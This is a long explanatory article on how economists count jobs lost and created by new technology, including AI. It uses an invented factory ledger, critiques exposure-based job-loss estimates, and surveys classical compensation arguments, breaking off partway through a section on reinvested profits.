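# Direct and Indirect Employment Effects of New Technology: Why Job-Loss Estimates Often Omit the Offsetting Jobs

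## What are the direct and indirect employment effects of a new technology?

The direct effect of a new technology is the loss of jobs when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The indirect effects are the jobs added and removed elsewhere, often in firms that never bought the machine, as prices, output and spending change. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Automation on Employment*, a survey of recent research by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, traces the fear of job losses from 1589, when William Lee met hostility and threats over a machine for knitting stockings, through the Luddite rebellion of 1811–1812, to John Maynard Keynes's warning of "technological unemployment" in 1930. Neither steam nor electricity brought the mass unemployment that some people had expected, but that history doesn't show how many jobs a particular machine removed or where the replacements appeared.

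The direct effect of a technology is the number of jobs lost because it takes over their tasks, with output held constant. If a bank buys a scanner and processes the same number of cheques with six fewer clerks, the direct effect is a loss of six jobs. The indirect effect is every other job gain or loss that the technology causes. If the scanner company hires a technician, and a nearby sandwich shop lets an assistant go because the six clerks no longer buy lunch there, both changes are part of the indirect effect. The technician's job is an offsetting job, meaning one that exists because of the technology and is subtracted from the direct loss.

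Both effects are differences between actual employment and what employment would have been without the technology (the counterfactual). If the scanner company would have hired the technician anyway, the scanner did not create that job.

A gross count covers only losses or only gains, and a net count subtracts one from the other. A town that loses 40 warehouse jobs to robots and gains 15 jobs at a robot depot has a gross loss of 40 and a net loss of 25. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), the final effect of artificial intelligence on employment depends on the relative size of job destruction and job creation.

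Three more terms describe where indirect changes occur. Complementary employment is work that becomes more valuable or more common because the technology is used, such as a radiographer's work running a hospital's new scanner. Upstream industries supply the industry that adopts the technology, as steel mills supply carmakers. Downstream industries use what the adopting industry produces, as taxi firms use cars.

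### A ledger for one factory

Suppose a factory employs 100 people, who each make 1,000 wooden window frames a year, and sells the frames for $100 each. It then installs machines that double each worker's output. Fifty people can now make the same 100,000 frames, so the direct effect is a loss of 50 jobs.

But output rises, because the factory cuts its price to $75 and its sales grow by 60 per cent, to 160,000 frames. At 2,000 frames per worker, that takes 80 people, so the extra sales restore 30 of the 50 lost jobs. The adopter-level effect, the net change at the firm that installed the technology, is therefore a loss of 20 jobs. Sales would have had to double for the factory to keep all 100 workers.

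Some of the new customers came from a competitor in another part of the country, which still uses the old method and charges $100. That competitor now sells 35,000 fewer frames and employs 35 fewer workers, an effect economists call business stealing.

The remaining entries are harder to trace. A machine builder elsewhere in the country employs 7 more people, and 3 repair technicians find work near the factory. A sawmill in the factory's region hires 10 people because the two frame makers it supplies now make 25,000 more frames between them than before.

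The factory's current customers also save money. They used to pay $13.5 million a year for 135,000 frames, 100,000 from the factory and 35,000 from the competitor. They now pay $12 million for 160,000. Suppose half of the $1.5 million they save goes to building firms, which hire 10 people to fit the extra frames, and the other half goes on other goods and services, such as haircuts and holidays, and supports another 10 jobs.

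Finally, shops and cafés depend on local wages. Suppose a region's shops gain or lose one job for every five gained or lost on the other entries. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, focuses on the losses. In its model, automation shifts income from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it on the sector's output, so demand falls as firms automate. The baseline version deliberately leaves out productivity gains, so it isolates one indirect loss and does not estimate the total effect on employment.

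| Entry | Factory's region | Rest of the country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the machines take over, at constant output | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Extra sales at the factory | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Competitor | 0 | −35 | −35 |
| Machine building and repair (upstream) | +3 | +7 | +10 |
| Sawmill (upstream) | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Building firms (downstream) | +7 | +3 | +10 |
| Other spending of the money saved | +5 | +5 | +10 |
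| Shops and cafés | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Net change | +6 | −24 | −18 |

The direct effect is −50 jobs, the indirect effect is +32 and the net effect is −18. If gross changes are counted separately for each region's shops, the technology removes 89 jobs and creates 71. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, and a headline could report any of them.

The numbers are invented, and the entries outside the factory could easily be larger or smaller. The ledger may also overstate the new jobs in two ways. It counts every new post as permanent, although the machine builder may need its 7 extra people only until it has delivered the order. It also counts every new post as if it went to someone who would otherwise have had no work. If the building firms hire fitters away from other employers who cannot replace them, total employment does not rise by 10. This is called crowding out, and an analyst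 who ignores it overstates the offsetting jobs.

The answer also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary:

| Boundary | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|
| The automated tasks | −50 |
| The factory | −20 |
| The industry (both frame makers) | −55 |
| The factory's region | +6 |
| The country | −18 |
| The country, if the competitor is abroad | +24 |

The job loss is smaller for the firm than for the task, because the factory sells more. It rises to 55 for the industry, because the competitor shrinks. The factory's region has a small net gain in jobs, since the sawmill and most of the fitters are there and the competitor is not. A mayor in that region could truthfully report that the machines had created jobs, even though they had eliminated jobs in the competitor's town.

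In the last row, the competitor is in another country and the other assumptions are unchanged. The country now gains 24 jobs, but the world as a whole still loses 18. The job losses among the competitor's 35 workers, and among the shop assistants who depended on their spending, now appear in another country's statistics.

Two studies using French data suggest that employment gains from new technology can come at the expense of competitors, domestic in the first study and foreign in the second. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters increased employment at the expense of their competitors, and the overall association between robot adoption and employment was negative. According to MIT News, hours worked rose by 10.9 per cent at the adopting firms, while a 20-percentage-point increase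 in robot use was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in industry employment. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, found that investment in manufacturing equipment raised an industry's employment only where the industry faced import competition. They attribute the gain to business that French firms took from foreign firms.

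### Conflicting uses of "direct" and "indirect"

Economists differ on which job gains and losses they call "direct" and which "indirect", so a reader can easily mistake two papers' estimates for measures of the same quantity.

One usage of "direct" and "indirect" comes from impact studies, which estimate how a project such as a new road or stadium affects a local economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *RIMS II Online Order and Delivery System*, a US government source of figures for such studies, uses a road as an example. Building the road increases the production of asphalt and concrete, which increases mining, and the workers hired for all this spend more in the region. Analysts call jobs in the industry that receives the initial spending direct, jobs at its suppliers indirect, and jobs that depend on workers' spending induced.

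An input-output calculation starts with a change in demand, whereas the ledger starts with a machine that saves labour. The calculation also counts only upstream effects, those on suppliers. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011) gives the example of a refrigerated warehouse that expands. The RIMS II estimate includes the warehouse's suppliers but leaves out any food manufacturers that move in nearby to use the new space. It would likewise leave out the building firms in the ledger.

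Terms vary even within impact analysis. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, which the Alliance for American Manufacturing supported, counts induced jobs as part of the indirect total. It also uses "forward linkages" to mean workers' spending, while Bess and Ambargis use the term to mean the supply of an industry's output to other industries.

The difference in starting point affects the estimate. An employment multiplier is the number of jobs elsewhere that an analyst attributes to each job gained or lost in one industry. (The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Frequently Asked Questions* instead defines it as the total change in jobs, including the initial change, divided by the initial change.) The Economic Policy Institute estimates about 744 indirect jobs per 100 direct ones in durable manufacturing, and its example is a factory that closes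 and stops ordering materials. Applying that figure to the 50 jobs the machines took over gives a further loss of about 372, but the frame factory is still open and buys more wood than before, and the sawmill is hiring.

In their survey on automation, Aghion and colleagues use "direct effect" for the net change in employment at the adopting firm, which is −20 in the ledger. In what they call the old view, automation reduces employment at the firm (a negative direct effect), but wages then fall, which encourages new activities that employ people (a positive indirect effect). In the new view, the automating firm becomes more productive, cuts its prices, sells more and hires (a positive direct effect), while its competitors lose business and workers (a negative indirect effect). Aghion and colleagues favour the new view, based on firm-level studies from France and several other countries.

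A new technology can also reduce employment at the firms that adopt it. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that by late 2025, employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 per cent further behind its earlier path than employment at non-adopters. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than extra layoffs, so a count of layoffs would have missed it.

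Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, define the direct effect as the change in the industry where productivity rises. The indirect effects occur among that industry's customers and suppliers and through higher demand in the whole economy. The direct effect therefore includes both the factory's extra sales and the competitor's losses.

| Usage | "Direct" in the ledger | "Indirect" in the ledger |
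|---|---|---|
| Task at constant output (the usage followed here) | −50 | +32 |
| Aghion and colleagues | −20 | −35 (the competitor) |
| Autor and Salomons | −55 | +37 |

From here on, "direct effect" means the jobs lost if output stays constant, so it can never be a gain. "Adopter-level effect" means the net change in employment at a firm that adopts the technology. If a paper uses these words differently, its findings are restated in these terms.

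### The "lump of labour" fallacy

Someone who treats the jobs a technology directly eliminates as its whole effect on employment may be assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy. The phrase probably goes back to David F. Schloss, according to *LOMPIGHEID*, an Angry Bear blog post on its history. In an 1891 article on why working men disliked piecework, Schloss traced their objection to the idea that a man who produced as much as he could was taking jobs from the unemployed.

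His example, as another post on Angry Bear retells it, was a worker who made washers with a machine. As the worker became more productive, the price of washers would fall, people would buy more of them, and others would have more work. The frame factory follows the same pattern, since it kept 80 people when it would have kept 50 with a fixed amount of work.

The amount of work is not fixed, but this doesn't mean that every lost job is replaced, because the amount may rise too little or even fall. No entry in the ledger depends on a fixed amount of work, and the country still ends up 18 jobs short. It would have ended up ahead with a different competitor or a larger response from customers. Only evidence about the particular case can show whether a technology produces a net gain or loss of jobs.

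History gives grounds for optimism. Food production employed about 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, and mass unemployment did not result. The economist Daniel Susskind describes such episodes as a contest between a substituting force, which displaces people from tasks, and a complementing force, which raises demand for their work at other tasks. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) argues that people who worried about machines in the past underestimated or ignored the complementing force. In an earlier lecture, Susskind (2025) called it "far harder to make out" than the substituting force.

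But Susskind does not think the complementing force must always win, and he calls the belief that it must the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". As HRM Online reports his argument, technological progress may well increase the amount of work to be done, but people will not necessarily be the best placed to do the extra work. Satellite navigation makes some human drivers better at their jobs today, but once software does the driving, it will make the software more efficient. This argument is about what could happen, and it is compatible with people having got most of the new work in the past.

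A net job count also doesn't show who gets the new jobs or what they pay. It treats a fitter hired in one region as offsetting a frame maker dismissed in another, even though the frame maker may have neither the skills for the fitter's job nor the means to move. Pay also doesn't necessarily recover when the number of jobs does. Autor and Salomons found that employment gains elsewhere in the economy reversed the losses in industries where productivity rose, but that labour's share of income, which also fell in those industries, did not recover in the same way.

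Some writers object to the way economists accuse others of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, describes this accusation as a common response to proposals to spread the available hours among more people, and calls the phrase "lump of labor" dismissive. A person can favour shorter hours, or expect a particular machine to cause a net loss of jobs, without believing that the amount of work is fixed.

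## Why do so many job-loss estimates leave out the offsetting jobs?

Most widely quoted estimates of jobs lost to technology start from a list of existing occupations. Analysts work out how much of each occupation a machine could do, then add up the people who work in it. At best, this measures the direct effect. Jobs that the technology would create are not on the list, so the method cannot count them.

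### How an exposure estimate is made

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could perform or assist. American researchers usually start with the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks of about 900 occupations. They score each task, average the scores for each occupation, choose a threshold and count the workers in every occupation above it.

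Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, who spend 40 per cent of their time drafting letters, 30 per cent updating records and 30 per cent visiting clients. A researcher gives a task 1 if AI alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if AI would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Letters get 1, records 0.5 and visits 0, so the occupation's time-weighted score is 0.55. If the threshold for exposure is 0.5, all 100,000 workers count as exposed, although they spend 30 per cent of their time with clients. If the researcher gave records 0.25 instead, the occupation would score 0.475 and none of the workers would count.

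Because the calculation leaves out prices and sales, it gives the same result whether faster letter-writing leads the employer to dismiss half the staff or take on twice as many clients.

### From 47 per cent to 9 per cent

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47 per cent of American workers in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, giving a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, provided enough data were available, and a 0 if not. They then chose nine variables from an occupational database that describe abilities they considered hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Using a statistical model of how the labels varied with these variables, they estimated a probability of computerisation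 for each of 702 occupations. The 47 per cent, about 65 million people, worked in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, which it did well. This showed that their judgements were consistent with the nine variables, but it could not show that the judgements were right.

Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" states the limits of its estimate. The estimate covers only where machines could replace people in jobs that existed in 2010, over "perhaps a decade or two", and the paper makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". It also sets aside wages, the cost of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether a firm automates a job when it could.

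Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability of automation and bookkeeping clerks 98 per cent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. In survey data they examined, only 4 per cent of the salespeople and 24 per cent of the clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

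Arntz and colleagues therefore turned to an international survey in which workers described their own tasks. They used the American answers to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with a worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then used these estimates to score each worker individually in 21 countries, and kept the cut-off at 70 per cent. Only 9 per cent of American workers scored above the cut-off. The average across all the countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

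The fall from 47 to 9 per cent is large because most of Frey and Osborne's probabilities were very high or very low, while Arntz and colleagues' individual scores lay closer to the middle. Some of this narrower spread may come from the method, since regression predictions usually vary less than the data behind them. The 9 per cent estimate also relies on Frey and Osborne's original 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues did not reassess what machines could do.

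The smaller figure is still gross, because Arntz and colleagues lowered the estimate of how many existing jobs machines could do but did not count new jobs. They listed three sources of employment that they had left out: the production of the new technology, the extra sales of firms that become more competitive, and the spending of workers whose incomes rise. A net figure cannot be calculated from a list of automatable jobs, but they also cited a separate model-based estimate that computerisation had added 11.6 million jobs on net in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

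The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job? Well, probably not* (2016) nevertheless presented the 9 per cent figure to general readers as good news. A loss of 9 per cent is better than one of 47 per cent, but it is a gross figure. It could accompany a net gain in jobs or, if enough jobs disappear elsewhere, an even larger net loss.

The choice of cut-off matters about as much as the choice between occupations and tasks. A later OECD working paper put 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries above the 70 per cent cut-off and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70 per cent, so lowering the cut-off to 50 per cent more than triples the count. A press item reposted by the Center for Jobs reported these shares as 210 million jobs "at risk". That total must include both groups, since 210 million would be 14 per cent of the jobs only if those countries had 1.5 billion workers.

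### The Senate staff report

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published a much larger number. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations by whether technology could, within ten years, automate them fully, partially, only with a person involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the result into a percentage of employees displaced. They then multiplied this percentage by the occupation's employment in 2023. The total across all occupations was 97 million displaced employees.

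Converting tasks to employees is the weakest step. The Senate staff's account of their method gives no formula for it, and any formula would need assumptions about adoption, prices and sales. The staff estimate that 40 per cent of registered nurses, or 1.3 million people, would lose their jobs. If machines took over 40 per cent of every nurse's work, hospitals could employ fewer nurses, but they could also treat more patients or give each patient more attention. The staff called such jobs "replaced" rather than "at risk", the term Frey and Osborne used.

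The total includes no new jobs. The staff considered them but argued that "artificial labor" could take those as well. For example, a factory worker who learned to code might find that a machine had taken the coding job too. Susskind makes a similar argument about the extra work that progress creates. This argument is a reason to expect few offsetting jobs, but the staff did not estimate how many there would be.

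The staff's treatment of Amazon shows how easily job gains can be left out. In the summary, the staff quote the chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce. A later table quotes him at greater length, and there he also expects "more people doing other types of jobs". The summary omits these jobs but doesn't misrepresent the net change he expects, because his forecast of a smaller workforce already includes them.

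The staff also wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and described their result as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Their subtitle omits these caveats and says the technologies "could destroy" nearly 100 million jobs. Some outlets exaggerated the findings further. The headline of Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) attributes the whole loss to AI, although the staff had included other kinds of automation. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* raises the staff's figure of 97 million to more than 100 million. Fox 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* describes an examination of 20 "workforce sectors", but 20 was the number of occupations in the staff's table of the largest losses.

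### Exposure research in 2026

Newer research has better evidence on what AI can do, but estimates of the number of exposed workers still depend heavily on the researchers' choices. One choice is how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with further software, integration or the ability to interpret images. The most widely used scores, which Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 in 2023, give these tasks half credit. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the number of exposed American workers with anything from no credit to full credit. It does this for both those scores and a new index, for which seven AI models rated 18,796 tasks with the help of recent news and research.

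| Credit for tasks that need further technology | Exposed workers, 2023 scores (millions) | Exposed workers, new index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The 2023 scores thus give anything from 5.5 million to 74.1 million exposed workers, even though GPT-4's task ratings are the same throughout. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit is right, because that depends on the purpose of the index. They add that the main ethical risk of such an index is that people will read it as a forecast of job losses.

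A high correlation between two indices can hide large differences in how they score office work, the focus of most current worry. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and its scores have a correlation above 0.9 with the 2023 scores. When the researchers removed the tasks they considered physically infeasible for AI, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The high overall correlation came largely from both indices giving low scores to physical work.

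Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if Claude's work-related use for that task reaches a minimum level, and it gives half weight to uses in which the model assists a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. The 33 per cent figure understates total AI use because it leaves out other companies' models.

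Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, although they found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. Angelo (2026), writing in Fortune, introduced the same research as a "warning" that AI could make "whole swathes of work" obsolete.

Frey and Osborne modelled their method partly on a prominent study that had identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate, which was a reason for caution about Frey and Osborne's own estimates.

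### Why the gains are missing

Most of these estimates cover only whether machines could do existing tasks, which is narrower than readers assume. An engineer can judge that without knowing anything about the market for the product. To count offsetting jobs as well, Frey and Osborne would have had to predict prices, sales, wages and household spending. They pointed out that no historical data existed on the effects of technologies still at an early stage.

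Lost jobs are also easier to locate. The jobs that machines took over at the frame factory had one employer and one job title, while the offsetting jobs were spread over several industries. A statistics agency can publish the number of people who make window frames, but it can't identify which hairdressers have jobs because window frames became cheaper.

Many of the gains also come later. The sawmill hires only after the factory has installed its machines, cut its price and sold more frames. Losses take time too, because firms adopt technology slowly. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which only 4 per cent of German firms had started, or were about to start, projects to digitise and connect their production. An exposure estimate ignores the delay in losses, counting a job as exposed as soon as a machine could do it, but leaves out the jobs that might follow.

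Some of the offsetting jobs will be in occupations that have no code in the statistics. Frey and Osborne had to exclude the "All Other" categories, which hold jobs that fit no detailed occupation, because the database had no information on them. These categories contained 4.6 million jobs and would probably include any job too new to have its own code. The World Economic Forum had to add emerging roles to the standard international list of occupations for its forecasts.

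Employers also announce layoffs, often with a reason, but they rarely announce that they have hired someone because a supplier's prices fell. The Senate staff want a law that would require companies to report layoffs caused by automation. Such reports would improve on the existing tallies of layoffs blamed on AI, but they would not cover hires or cuts in recruitment like those Bonin and colleagues found in Denmark. Exposure estimates also leave out some losses, such as the jobs of shop assistants whose customers have lost theirs.

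### When a gross count is the right number

People who lose their jobs need an income, and perhaps retraining, whether or not an employer somewhere else is hiring. In the ledger, the country had a net loss of 18 jobs, but 59 people lost their jobs, including 20 at the factory, 35 at its competitor and 4 at shops in the rest of the country. A retraining office that planned for 18 people would have no room for most of the 59 who might need it.

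That office needs a count of people who lose their jobs, and an exposure estimate is only a rough guide to that count. The office could have used an exposure score to identify frame makers as a group to watch, but not to predict how many would lose their jobs, because that depended on sales.

The choice of index also affects who gets help. Frey and Osborne and Arntz and colleagues all found the highest risk among people with low pay and little education. Arntz and colleagues concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, but that low-qualified workers would suffer most from the adjustment and would need retraining. In Anthropic's data on current AI, by contrast, the most exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average than workers with no exposure.

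Mouchel and colleagues found that the 2023 scores place 4.7 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in exposed occupations. The share is 0.5 per cent in their own index when it is adjusted to match the use of Claude, partly because Claude's users tend to have well-paid office jobs. A retraining programme based on the adjusted index would offer the lowest-paid workers almost nothing. They recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

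### Forecasts that publish both sides

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* estimates both gains and losses by 2030, with 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced, a net increase of 78 million. It draws on a late-2024 survey of more than 1,000 employers with a combined 14.1 million workers in 55 economies.

This figure subtracts losses from gains, which exposure estimates do not do, but it does not isolate the effect of technology. The totals also reflect economic conditions, demographic change and the green transition, according to the announcement republished by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. The growing occupations include care workers, teachers and farmworkers. A care home that hires because the population is ageing would have hired without AI, so counting its new jobs as offsetting ones would overstate the jobs technology creates, the opposite error to leaving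 the gains out.

Kowatek's *AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030*, a reposted news article, makes this mistake in its headline. The article also criticises CNN for highlighting that 40 per cent of employers expected to cut staff where AI could automate tasks, when two-thirds planned to hire people with AI skills. Both figures are shares of employers, not jobs, so an employer that plans to dismiss five people counts as much as one that plans to dismiss five thousand.

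Adding up employers' plans does not give the change in total employment, even though employers know their own plans better than outside forecasters do. A firm that expects to take customers from a competitor will report growth, but the competitor may not foresee the loss. Two firms that hope to recruit the same specialist will report two new jobs. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet and most small ones, since the average respondent had up to 14,000 workers. According to WORKTECH Academy, the 170 million new jobs equal 14 per cent of current employment, which implies a total of about 1.2 billion workers. The surveyed employers had little more than 1 per cent of them.

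The survey is therefore useful evidence of what large employers expected in late 2024, but it cannot support a precise net figure, especially for AI. The net figure is the difference between two large numbers, so moderate errors in both can erase it. If 30 per cent fewer jobs appeared than the Forum expects, and 30 per cent more disappeared, about 119 million jobs would be created and 120 million displaced.

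## By what routes does a labour-saving machine create jobs, and when do they fail?

A labour-saving machine can create jobs by six main routes: the work of building it, lower prices, higher incomes, reinvested profits, lower wages and new products. Economists call these compensation effects and had identified most of them by 1821. Each depends on a condition that doesn't always hold.

### Building the machines

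Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, described a city that replaces its water-carriers with pipes. The carriers lose their work, but carpenters, masons and smiths find work building the system. But a city lays its pipes once, while the carriers would have carried water every year.

In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx objected more generally that making a machine must take less labour than the machine saves. Otherwise its product would cost at least as much as the handmade version, and nobody would have a reason to buy the machine. The machine's price also includes a profit for its maker, which widens the gap between the labour it saves and the labour needed to make it.

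This argument holds if output stays the same and the machine's makers earn at least as much as the workers it replaces. Suppose a machine costs $300,000 and saves ten years of work at $40,000 a year. If its makers and their suppliers also earn $40,000, the $300,000 can cover at most 7.5 years of their work. If they live in a poorer country and earn $20,000, it could cover up to 15 years, so the machine could create more work than it removed.

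The argument also compares the labour of building a machine with the labour it saves over its whole life, so it doesn't rule out a temporary gain in jobs. Suppose six people take a year to build a machine that then does one worker's job for ten years, and factories order ten of these machines every year.

| Year | People building machines | Workers replaced by machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
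| 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 |
| 11 and later | 60 | 100 |

For six years the machines create more jobs than they remove, and from the eighth year they create fewer, because the number of builders depends on each year's orders while the number of workers replaced depends on all the machines in use. For the builders to permanently outnumber the workers replaced, orders would have to grow by about 11 per cent every year. Marx recognised this, writing that to keep the extra mechanics in work, "one carpet manufacturer after another must displace workmen by machines". A job count taken during an installation boom can therefore make the lasting effect on employment look much better than it is.

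Corrocher, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation and the labor market*, add two more objections. Machine builders automate too, and now use robots to help make robots. Firms also often buy a new machine to replace an old one, which Corrocher and colleagues consider the most common case. In that case the builders would have had similar work anyway, so their jobs don't offset those lost to the new machine.

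### Lower prices

In 1821 the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch imagined an improvement that let a tenth of the workers make the same quantity of cotton goods and cut the price by nine-tenths. He denied that the other nine-tenths of the workers would lose their jobs, because people would buy far more cotton goods at the lower price (Ishii, 2018, *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*).

Whether they would buy enough depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition for a single industry. If each worker produces A units, then L workers produce A × L. Bessen assumes that wages are the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to cost. The price, p, is then the wage divided by A, so it halves when output per worker doubles. Customers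 buy a quantity D(p), and since the industry sells what it makes:

L = D(p) / A

If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the quantity sold is proportional to A^e. Dividing by A shows that employment is proportional to A^(e − 1). Employment rises with productivity if e is more than 1, falls if e is less than 1 and stays the same if e is 1.

In McCulloch's example, A rises tenfold, so with an elasticity of 0.5 the cotton industry would lose 68 per cent of its workers. The next table shows what happens to an industry with 1,000 workers when output per worker doubles.

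| Elasticity | Sales if the price halves | Workers if the price halves | Workers if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 707 | 577 |
| 1 | × 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | 1,414 | 770 |

The last column applies if firms keep half of the saving as profit. The industry then needs an elasticity of about 2.4 to avoid job losses, so 1.5 is no longer enough. The column also applies to a fully competitive industry in which labour accounts for only half the cost, because doubling output per worker then lowers the total cost by only a quarter.

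The frame factory in the ledger, for example, sold 60 per cent more when it cut its price by a quarter, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6. If it had halved the price and customers had kept responding at the same rate, it would have needed about 155 workers instead of 80. Some of those customers would have come from the competitor, so the industry as a whole would have gained less.

Say offered printing as evidence for this route. One printer did the work of 200 copyists, so printers could outnumber the old copyists only if the output of books grew more than 200-fold. Say believed that this happened "in a very little time", and guessed that the whole book trade came to employ 100 times as many people as before. He gave no counts to support either claim.

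Elasticity can also fall as a product gets cheaper. Bessen draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value some uses of a good more than others. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. Suppose the values of a product's uses are spread evenly between $0 and $100. At a price of $80, customers buy it only for the most valuable fifth of its uses, and a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 4 per cent. The same cut raises sales by 1 per cent at $50 and by only a quarter of 1 per cent at $20. Productivity growth can therefore add jobs in an industry while its product is expensive and remove them once the product is cheap. Bessen's estimates for cotton cloth, steel and cars follow this pattern.

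Extra sales require no extra workers if the machine does all of the work. Complete automation of an occupation was rare in the second half of the twentieth century. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation.

### Higher incomes

When a product gets cheaper, customers may also have money left over for other things. In *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, Say calculated that twenty men pounding grain by hand near Paris would cost 12,000 francs a year, whereas a mill to do their work might cost a one-time 20,000 francs. He described the resulting rise in consumers' income as "an increase which costs nothing to any body". McCulloch likewise argued that the money people saved on cotton "would not be permitted to lie idle" but would be spent on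 other products, and that the industries making them would hire the displaced workers.

Suppose, for example, that workers in the industry with an elasticity of 0.5 earn $30,000 a year. When the price halves, customers' spending on the industry's product falls from $30 million to $21.2 million, which leaves them $8.8 million for other goods. The 293 dismissed workers together used to earn the same amount, so the $8.8 million is enough to employ all of them if other industries pay the same wages and have no other costs.

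With an elasticity of 1.5, customers instead spend $12.4 million more on the cheaper product and less on everything else. The industry gains 414 workers and other industries lose 414. In this simple economy, elasticity determines where people work but not how many have jobs. Restrepo (2023) similarly argues in *Automation* that in more realistic economies, demand elasticities determine how much activity moves between firms and industries, which has no clear implication for total employment.

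The weak point in McCulloch's argument is the $8.8 million in wages that the 293 workers have lost. If they spend that much less, they cancel out the customers' extra spending, and other industries sell no more than before. McCulloch's friend David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, raised this objection in a letter of June 1821. He argued that cheaper goods might not benefit everyone, because fewer people would have the wages to buy them. Marx later wrote that the machine changed the dismissed workers "from buyers into non-buyers", so the people who made food and clothes for them could lose their jobs too.

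Dismissed workers can usually live on savings or benefits for a while, so the cancellation is seldom complete. But for all 293 to find work, someone has to spend more than before, such as a firm that invests or a government that borrows. The route also creates fewer domestic jobs if customers save the money, buy imports or choose goods that take little labour to make.

Evidence from the late twentieth century is fairly encouraging about this route. Using data from 19 countries over more than 35 years, Autor and Salomons (2017) found in *Does productivity growth threaten employment*, as in their 2018 paper, that job gains elsewhere generally outweighed the losses in industries where productivity rose. They attribute the gains to higher incomes and consumption. However, productivity also rises for reasons other than labour-saving machines, such as better materials, so the finding does not show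 that automation alone would have had the same result.

### Reinvested profits

A firm that doesn't pass its savings on to customers may use them to expand. It might build a second factory, which needs builders at first and then staff.

Ricardo originally believed that capital no longer needed in one trade would employ the same amount of labour in another. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he said he had been mistaken and argued that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to workers, because an employer could pay for the machine with money that used to pay wages.

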